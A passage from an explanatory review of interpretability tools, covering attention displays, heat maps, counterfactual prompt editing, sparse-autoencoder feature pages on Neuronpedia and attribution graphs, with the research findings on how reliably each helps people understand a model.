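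BertViz shows one text at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws the queries and keys from many texts as dots on a single embedding map, so that a query tends to lie near the keys it gives most weight to. Queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so the software moves them together by adding the same list of numbers to every key. This changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged. The software then projects the map using PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and the method the user chooses introduces its own distortions.

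Before building AttentionViz, Yeh and colleagues interviewed five researchers about what they wanted from attention displays. One hoped the displays would expose a model that gives the right answer while "looking at the wrong thing". This natural reading of the lines assumes that a large weight means a large influence. If a specialist reads them this way, members of the public probably will too.

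The newest of these tools is HeadVis, built at Anthropic (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *HeadVis*). The user picks a head from a scatterplot, for instance one with a high induction score. If a text contains A B and A later appears again, an induction head links the new A to the old B, which helps the model predict that B comes next. HeadVis then shows passages from a large dataset in which the chosen head has its largest attention weights. Since June 2026, Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, has offered the tool for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the example of a text that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*. When the user points at part of the name, orange lines lead back to the tokens it takes information from, and grey lines lead to later tokens that take information from it.

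Seeing many passages protects the reader from naming a head after what it does in one sentence, a mistake that is easy to make with BertViz. Earlier research had described a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the width of a line of text. HeadVis showed that the same head also links the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, and the parts of years, so that in 1776 it links "776" to "1". The model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in this way, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head made the link strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that browsing had not revealed.

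### A bold line that carries little

Suppose the token with weight 0.9 has a value vector of length 0.1, and the token with weight 0.1 has one of length 5. The first contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the sum and the second 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. BertViz would draw the line for the first token much more boldly, although the second contributes more than five times as much. The sum has a length between 0.41 and 0.59, depending on the directions of the two vectors, so most of it always comes from the second token.

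Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that BERT can give a token a large attention weight even when the token contributes little. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded both the weights and the lengths of the value vectors. The separator, a token that marks the end of a paragraph, received very large weights but had short vectors, so it contributed little. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). Commas and full stops showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This explains why earlier researchers could change the weights on separators without changing BERT's predictions. An attention head seems to put its weight on the separator when there is no useful information to take from other tokens.

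The problem is smaller for ordinary words, whose attention weights and vector lengths were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.06). Across all tokens, a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length. The 50-fold difference in the example above is therefore extreme, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. In BERT, common words also had shorter vectors but not smaller weights, so a display of weights overstates the contribution of words such as "the".

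In today's language models, the first token of a text plays a role like the separator's, receiving a large share of attention whatever it is. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) discusses this pattern, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can take information from the first, but not the reverse, and reviews evidence that such early tokens combine large attention weights with small values. BertViz shows the pattern as a fan of bold lines leading to the first word. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites newer work arguing that the sink holds information about the input as a whole, so a designer who hides these lines could remove something that matters.

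A better fix is to base each line's thickness on the weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a model that translates German into English, using sentences in which people had already marked the corresponding words. The products matched the human markings more closely than the weights did. Computing the products requires no extra run of the model, so there is little reason for a public display to show weights alone.

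### Information that has already moved

Even a line of the right thickness shows only one step in one layer. Suppose a text has three tokens, A, B and C. In the first layer, B gives weight 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself, while C gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, C gives weight 0.9 to B and 0.1 to itself. The second layer's display has no line from C to A, but some of the information C gets from B came from A.

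*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a method that keeps track of this. A transformer adds each head's output to the token's existing activation, so rollout counts half of each new activation as old content and half as incoming. B's activation after the first layer is then 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B. In the second layer, C takes 0.45 from B and keeps 0.55 of its own. Multiplying along the paths gives C's final shares, which are 0.18 from A (0.45 × 0.4), 0.27 from B (0.45 × 0.6) and 0.55 from C itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) presents the general form of this calculation.

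Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five, so the lines in those layers did little to show which words mattered. With rollout, the correlation in the last layer was 0.71.

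The success did not carry over to a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to judge the sentiment of sentences. The correlation between its last-layer attention and another measure of influence was 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout also ignores the values and the other calculations in each layer, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout's results as a description of what attention passes on, not of how the activations develop.

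The end of a line still has meaning despite mixing. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that a token's contribution to its own activation shrinks from layer to layer, but typically remains the largest single one. However, a line can lead to a word unrelated to the reason for it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". They traced this to an earlier head, which had moved information from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". The later head tends to link a place to something that doesn't fit with it, in this case one African country to another. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

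A non-specialist could not have worked this out from the attention lines. Luger and colleagues needed to see the features behind the attention weight and to type in their own sentences. They say the open-source release of Anthropic's *headvis*, an unmaintained reference version, leaves out custom sentences. An auditor with only this version can browse a head's behaviour but can't test a guess about it.

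### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute over what attention displays can explain with *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They tested this mostly on recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older type of model that reads text word by word.

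Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average correlation of about 0.44 with the ranking by gradient, a measure described below, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its average correlation with the ranking by the effect of leaving each word out was 0.34. In simpler models that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.67, which suggests that mixing is a large part of the reason for the weaker correlation.

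Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost completely different. In a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. One exception was a model that looked for signs of diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention usually did change the output, perhaps because a few words in the notes were enough to determine the answer.

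Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. Because the model had learned its weights together with everything else, a real model might never produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

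They proposed tests that take account of the whole model. The simplest gives every word equal weight. This hardly affected performance on two sets of news texts, so those datasets could not be used to judge attention either way. Next, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, although the attention in these models differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's alternatives had. Finally, they used each set of weights in a simpler model that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative attention. The higher score with the original weights indicates that they contained some information about which words were useful for the task.

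The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, and warn anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" to be careful with attention. An auditor needs a faithful explanation. If two models rank job applicants identically, but only one puts attention weight on the applicant's date of birth, then a missing attention line to that date does not show that the ranking ignores age. Jain and Wallace's objection therefore still applies to auditing, even though the alternative attention weights they used were unrealistic.

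Later work mostly looked for ways to improve on raw attention weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and counted how many it took to change the model's decision. Attention combined with gradients predicted the important words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021), however, reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure a word's influence already exist.

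By 2025 many researchers had settled on using attention as partial evidence. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds it into other explanation methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) studies a model that predicts which laws apply to a case. It presents the sentences with the most attention as an explanation, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible way to use attention, because the removal tests whether those sentences affected the prediction.

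A recent experiment on language models gives another reason for the second step. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. At the highest setting, attention to these words rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model predicted text no better or worse. A larger Llama model may have become slightly worse, and gains and losses in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. The models were all small (at most about 3 billion parameters). Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens away, while the key predictions depended on words 40 to 90 tokens away. These limits weaken the result, but it agrees with Jain and Wallace's.

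### How heat maps estimate influence

Bastings and Filippova were referring to methods that produce heat maps. These methods start from the output, such as the score a model gives an application, and estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it. There are three common approaches.

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each number in the input, in other words how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. For text, the software combines the slopes of all the numbers in a word's embedding. Integrated gradients, as *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) puts it, accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The baseline x′ might be an empty text or a black image, and the path is usually a straight line:

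IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt.

Occlusion means removing or blanking out one part of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Abnar and Zuidema did this by blanking out words, and Jain and Wallace by omitting them.

The three can disagree about the same model. Suppose a ranking model adds one point if an application mentions a nursing degree, and an applicant mentions it twice. The score is min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the first mention is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the same for the second mention.

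| Method | Calculation | Shading on each mention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change to a or b leaves the score at 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | With either mention removed, the score is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | As a and b grow together from 0 to 1, the score rises only for the first half of the path | 0.5 |

The gradient and occlusion maps would both leave the degree unshaded, even though a full point of the score depends on it. They correctly show that changing only one mention would not change the score. Integrated gradients distributes the full point across the input, but the result depends on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no shading, even if the model is responding to a dark patch on a scan. Interfaces should therefore label each heat map with its method and baseline, in words a non-specialist can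 understand, such as "what happens if we delete this word".

### Testing maps on scrambled models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that reflects the model should change too. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that produces much cleaner pictures, barely changed when the upper layers were random. In a second test, models trained on randomly shuffled labels still produced some maps that clearly outlined the object.

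Adebayo and colleagues compared these heat maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without any training. The maps are convincing because they reproduce outlines already in the photograph, and a crisp outline of a bird looks like evidence that the model recognises birds.

Later papers questioned how much the test can show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can distort the result. If every picture has one object on a plain background, different models may all depend on the same pixels, and similar maps would then be correct. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that strong activations in the lower layers still tend to affect the output strongly after the upper layers are randomized, so the maps should not change completely.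 They also showed that maps of meaningless noise pass the test easily. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and a method that fails needs a good defence before anyone shows it to the public.

### How people read shaded words

People can misread a heat map even when it is faithful to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers sentences in which each word's colour indicated its importance to a model, then asked how important particular words had been. Word length and other irrelevant properties affected people's ratings, even though the colour already gave the answer. This may be partly because a long word fills a larger coloured area than a short one of the same shade.

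Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the shades to compensate for the words that people tend to overrate or underrate, and they also tried replacing the shading with bar charts. Both methods reduced some of the distortions. Bars are the easier choice for a public interface, because adjusted shades no longer match the underlying numbers and an auditor would need to know about the adjustment.

Reading a heat map correctly is useful only if it helps people predict what the model will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) reports a study in which 64 participants looked at examples of an image classifier's decisions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for new images. Participants who saw the maps were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who didn't. The maps helped people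 notice some of the details the classifier was sensitive to, but people were still poor at predicting when it would fail.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether to accept an image classifier's answers. Heat maps were no more helpful than similar images from the training data. On the difficult task of telling dog breeds apart, people using heat maps with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of the image the model relied on, and these are usually on the dog even when the model gets the breed wrong. This study used images, so results for text could differ, though users of ELIA, an interface for exploring language models, rated its heat map poorly.

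### Changing the words and watching the answer

People can also change the words in a prompt instead of reading an estimate of each word's influence. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that does this systematically. The user enters a prompt and a condition for the answer, such as containing the name of a certain drug. The software creates many altered versions of the prompt, runs the model five times on each and records how often the answer meets the condition.

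Deleting single words at random would produce broken sentences, and a model's response to these is weak evidence of how it treats normal text. LLM Analyzer therefore uses a sentence's grammar to divide it into pieces that can be removed without breaking it. For example, it can remove "in the neck" from "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", but not "neck" without "in". In a test on 5,000 sentences from five fields, the method produced about 46 versions per sentence, and 97 per cent of them contained no new grammatical errors. Users can also replace a piece, merge pieces or keep some fixed.

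The results appear in a table with one row for each version. The heading shades each piece of the prompt by its average contribution, which makes it a heat map based on occlusion. The user can also group the rows by two or more pieces and see how often the answer meets the condition when all, some or none of them are present. In the nursing example, this grouping would show that the score falls only when both mentions are missing.

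Cheng and colleagues illustrate the tool with a medical exam question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. GPT-3.5 correctly recommended the drug nitrofurantoin. It usually did so again for versions of the prompt that kept both the week of pregnancy and the main symptom, but for 20 of them it mostly chose something else. The researchers then changed 22 weeks to 38, when the drug is no longer suitable. The model usually changed its answer, but it still recommended the drug for some versions of the prompt. A doctor could use this finding without knowing anything about attention or gradients.

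Eight people tried LLM Analyzer in sessions of about an hour. After a demonstration, they had 20 minutes to work out why GPT-3.5 gave its answer to a question that required combining several facts, what would change that answer and what would keep it the same. All eight finished, and one discovered that removing two apparently irrelevant pieces of text made the model answer wrongly. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool 4.62 on average for exploring what-if questions, but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer and 3.62 for finding out what keeps it the same. Two struggled to interpret the contribution scores behind the shading. Everyone looked at the shaded heading first, but participants also returned to the altered texts to check what they had found.

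All eight participants had used language models before, and seven knew methods for explaining AI, so the study provides little evidence about non-specialists. It also had no comparison group and did not score how well participants understood the model, so it is unclear whether they would have learned as much by editing the prompt by hand. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the extra mental effort of dealing with so many options. Their method also works best when the condition is simple. It is easy to check whether an answer contains a drug's name, but much harder to define a condition for an essay or a long piece of advice.

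LLM Analyzer needs only the model's answers, so it works with commercial models whose activations are secret, but it cannot show what happens between the prompt and the answer. If changing the date of birth on an application changes its ranking, an auditor has evidence that the model uses age, whatever the attention lines look like. If the ranking stays the same, the model may still infer the applicant's age from the year of a degree, which the auditor will discover only by thinking to change that year too.

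## Feature pages and circuit diagrams

Editing a prompt can show that a word matters, but not what the model does with it. To find out, researchers study parts of the model one at a time. They give each part a page with examples of what activates it and a short description of what it seems to detect. They also draw diagrams of how the parts influence each other. The approach began with networks that classify photographs, and most of the evidence on whether people can learn from such pages still comes from those networks.

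### Pictures made to excite a unit

An image network consists of layers of units. Each unit applies one small filter across the whole image and outputs a high number wherever the filter matches. In GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier with about 7,000 units, early units respond to stripes, textures and colours, and later ones to objects or parts of objects.

The obvious way to learn what a unit responds to is to search a large collection for the photographs that activate it most. Feature visualization creates a picture from scratch instead. The software starts with random noise and uses gradients, as some heat maps do, to adjust the pixels so that the unit's activation rises. It repeats this step many times:

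x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation and η the size of the step. This alone produces noisy pictures, so developers add rules that favour smoother ones. The striking images in publications therefore owe something to the developers' choices as well as to the network.

An activation atlas combines such pictures with an embedding map. It collects activations from many photographs, lays them out with t-SNE or UMAP, divides the layout into a grid and creates one picture for the average activation in each square. Visitors can see what each region represents because it shows patterns instead of dots. But the layout has the same distortions as the underlying map, and an average may not resemble any of the photographs behind it.

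### Can people predict what excites a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised pictures help people predict what activates a unit of GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised pictures, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence when shown the photographs.

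Only ten people took part in that experiment, but a second one with 23 participants gave the same result. It also found no significant difference between people who knew such networks and people who did not, which is encouraging for public interfaces. Accuracy depended on the number of examples. With only one, it was 65 per cent for synthesised pictures and 73 per cent for photographs, so a page that shows one picture per unit leaves out much of what readers could learn.

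*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested supporters' claim that feature visualizations reveal which part of an image causes a unit's activation. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph would change the activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with synthesised pictures and 60 per cent with no pictures. Simpler kinds of example helped about as much as the synthesised pictures.

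*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original test to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped participants more than synthesised pictures did for every network, with accuracy of about 80 per cent. None of the newer and larger networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

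Their most important result came from changing the two test photographs, which had been the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two networks, the researchers instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of activations and kept the examples the same. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised pictures. A photograph at the 99th percentile is still an extreme case, so people had learned little beyond how the unit behaves at its peak. Most images that visitors upload to an interface will be much less extreme.

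### Pictures that can deceive an auditor

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer could manipulate the pictures synthesised to show what a unit responds to. They added a small circuit to an image network. It included a classifier that distinguished photographs from synthesised pictures, which is easy because synthesised pictures start as noise. The circuit's final unit responded to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthesised pictures. Anyone who visualised the unit would see doughnuts, although it ignored doughnuts in photographs.

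The team used the same trick to make all the pictures in the network's last layer show the *Mona Lisa*. This lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether any company would do this, but they conclude that an auditor who did not train the model cannot rely on the pictures.

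The synthesised pictures have problems even when nobody has tampered with the network. Photographs of the same class, such as cats, should activate similar units in each layer, and so should a good synthesised picture of that class. But in the first two thirds of an unmodified network's layers, the synthesised pictures produced activations about as different from those of photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

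Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improved version of the method can be reliable for every network, because you can infer little about the rest of a function from its peak. Suppose two units respond to stripes, and s is the amount of striping in an image, from 0 to 1. One unit's activation is s and the other's is s¹⁰. Both peak on the same fully striped picture, but for an image with s = 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is 0.11. The argument also applies when a page shows only the few photographs that activate a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

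### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Pages for language models usually describe features from a sparse autoencoder, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has units and so has to spread each property over many of them. The autoencoder tries to undo this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give its two steps for an activation x:

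z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list z with one strength per feature. The function f sets negative strengths to zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the autoencoders that Li and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, x has 2,304 numbers and z has 16,384. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

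‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

The researcher's choice of λ affects which features training produces. Suppose one description of an activation uses two features with a total strength of 7 and leaves an error of 1, while another uses five features with a total strength of 12 and leaves no error. With λ = 0.1, the loss (the quantity training minimises) is 1.7 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so training favours the five features. With λ = 0.5, the losses are 4.5 and 6, so it favours the two. The formula also doesn't refer to human concepts, so although many features turn out to be recognisable, each one needs checking.

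### Reading a feature page

Neuronpedia is the largest public collection of these pages, with more than 50 million searchable features and other directions from open models such as GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its featured releases include Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 3 models. Every feature page has its own link, so a second auditor can open the same page as the first.

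Li and colleagues, for example, explored feature 983 in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature's page has the label "references to plants and plant-related topics" and several kinds of evidence that readers can use to check it.

The top examples are the passages in which the feature was most active, with the responsible tokens highlighted. For the Gemma 2 features, Neuronpedia searched 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The page can only show examples that occur in this sample.

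The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. A density of 0.01 per cent would mean about 470 tokens in this sample, so the top ten examples would show only a small part of the feature's behaviour. A feature active on a tenth of all tokens is unlikely to represent something as specific as plants.

The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens estimate what the feature does to the model's output. The software multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn an activation into a score for each possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are listed as promoted and the lowest-scoring as suppressed. For feature 983, the promoted tokens include "plant" and "planted". Because the calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, the lists are a better guide to features near the end of Gemma-2-2B's 26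 layers than to one in layer 4.

A text box lets visitors type a sentence and see which of its tokens activate the feature. It compensates for the weaknesses of the rest of the page better than any other part, because visitors can try cases that the examples do not cover.

When a visitor uses the steering control, the software intervenes in the model's writing by adding the feature's direction to its activations, multiplied by a strength that the visitor chooses. Li and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Turning feature 983 up filled the continuation with plants, while turning it down moved the text on to the surroundings and the speaker's emotions. Such an experiment shows that the direction can affect the output, but strong steering may create activations that never occur in normal use. On AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on Neuronpedia,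 even simple baselines outperform autoencoders at steering.

### How software writes and scores a label

The language model that labels a feature usually receives the feature's top examples and is asked what they have in common. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes two failures of this approach. Neuronpedia's older method labelled one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, although nearly all its promoted tokens were names of cities. It labelled another "citation numbers", although the only consistent pattern was that the next token was always an 8. The newer method, which also gives the labelling model the promoted tokens and the tokens that follow each peak, labelled these features "cities" and "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the newer method may miss subtler patterns in longer texts, because it often works from lists of tokens without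 their context.

A common way to score a label is to give another language model the label and some text, without the feature's activations, and ask it to predict how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a version that takes less compute, the model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Both scores depend on which passages are in the test. Given only the label for feature 983, a model would predict no activation for a sentence about a car plant. The feature does respond to the word "plant" when it means a factory, but this error lowers the label's score only if the test includes such a sentence.

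The choice of text can also make a label useless before scoring begins. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a small model that OpenAI trained only on Python code. The usual labelling method described its parts as "snippets of code", which is true of all of the model's input. Ordinary Python files also contained comments and names that were absent from the model's training data, and the top examples made no sense until Neuronpedia removed them. Both high and low activations were meaningful in this model. One unit was most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted", so a page with only the highest activations would have missed its response to "sorted".

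### The interpretability illusion for BERT

The clearest warning about top examples comes from Google. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, set out to find meaningful units in the final layer of BERT, which represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences that activated each unit most. When they used one collection, many units seemed to have an obvious meaning. When they used another, the same units seemed to mean something else. Here is what they found for unit 221:

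| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They described an event and began with a date |
| Online novels | A character took an object out of a pocket, coat or case |

Like Unit 221, other units had different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 per unit across the four. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples but only 14 per cent of the random selections, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences.

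The researchers then repeated the exercise with random directions in place of units, and both annotators saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top examples. Because random directions give top examples that look as meaningful as those of learned units, coherent examples are poor evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The neighbours of whichever sentence lies furthest along a direction will probably also score highly, and they will share its topic. Similarly, the most north-easterly towns of mainland Scotland are fishing ports and those of Italy lie near the Slovenian border, but "north-east" means neither of these things. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the cluster furthest along a direction differs between them. In the Quora collection,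 the most unusual 1 per cent of sentences accounted for 48 per cent of all top examples, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

People's readiness to see patterns contributed too. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Some directions kept their meaning. The team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a unit's range. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs in any single collection, but only 1.9 per cent in all four. Most of what a reader could learn about a unit from one collection would therefore be wrong, or at least incomplete, for other texts.

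The study examined an old model, mostly its final layer, and did not test sparse autoencoder features, which researchers designed to have fewer meanings. The passages behind Neuronpedia's Gemma 2 pages also come from a much more varied source than Quora. Still, an auditor working with job applications or medical notes should not assume that a label based on general web text will hold for those texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections, which an interface could do automatically by showing the top examples from each in separate columns.

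### Finding, interpreting and checking a feature

Most visitors start with a concept but don't know which feature to open. ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues built for this situation, has three stages.

The user types a concept, and a language model suggests a more precise wording. For "plant", it proposed a phrase about cultivation and agriculture. The software then compares the wording with the labels of all the features and ranks the layers by their number of close matches. In the example, this ranking led the user to layer 4.

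To interpret the features of that layer, the user browses a UMAP map with the matches highlighted and opens one. A chart then ranks passages twice, once by how strongly they activate the feature and once by how similar they are to its label. If the label is good, the two rankings agree. A passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label suggests that the label is missing something. This is how the user discovered that feature 983 also responds to factories.

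In the last stage, the user types new sentences and tries steering. In a second example, a feature seemed to concern heroic films. When the user tested it with their own sentences, it responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user could discover that the feature was for entertainment franchises without knowing how a sparse autoencoder works.

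The weak point is the first step, finding a feature. Both the search and the map use the text of the labels rather than the features' directions, so two features appear close together if a language model described them in similar words. As with Hussein and colleagues' map, a search can miss whatever the labels leave out, and the checks at the end only help with features that someone opens.

Twelve students tried ConceptViz in sessions of about 80 minutes. They looked for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their own. Their average ratings on a five-point scale ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow. Li and colleagues did not report whether the students found the right features, and they did not compare ConceptViz with another tool. All twelve students studied computer science, had taken part in research on language models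 and knew something about sparse autoencoders, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a member of the public would manage.

### Attribution graphs

A feature page describes one feature across many texts, while an attribution graph shows how multiple features combined to produce one next token. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 and soon released a public version. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that users can make graphs for their own prompts, annotate and share them, and change features to test their hypotheses.

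The graph describes the original model indirectly, through a replacement model whose calculations are easier to follow. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block that processes every token separately. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate this block, using sparse features like those of an autoencoder. The replacement model has transcoders in place of all these blocks.

The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so the software makes two corrections for each prompt. It copies the attention weights from the original model's run, and it adds error nodes that make up for whatever the transcoders got wrong at each layer and token. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

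The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another, calculated as the first node's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a feature for Texas, 2 from a feature for capitals and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and the one sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

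A full graph has far too many nodes to read, so the software removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The user then groups features that seem to do the same job, such as several that respond to Texas, and names each group. Another user might choose different groups or names, and the resulting diagram would suggest a different explanation of the same calculation.

### From Dallas to Austin

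The best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model seems to use both a two-step route through Texas and a memorised connection between the two cities. In the two-step route, the token "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups contribute to features that promote "Austin". The memorised connection appears in the graph as a direct edge from Dallas to Austin.

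The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had only accompanied the answer, the swap should have made no difference. The probes for birth years did not provide this kind of evidence.

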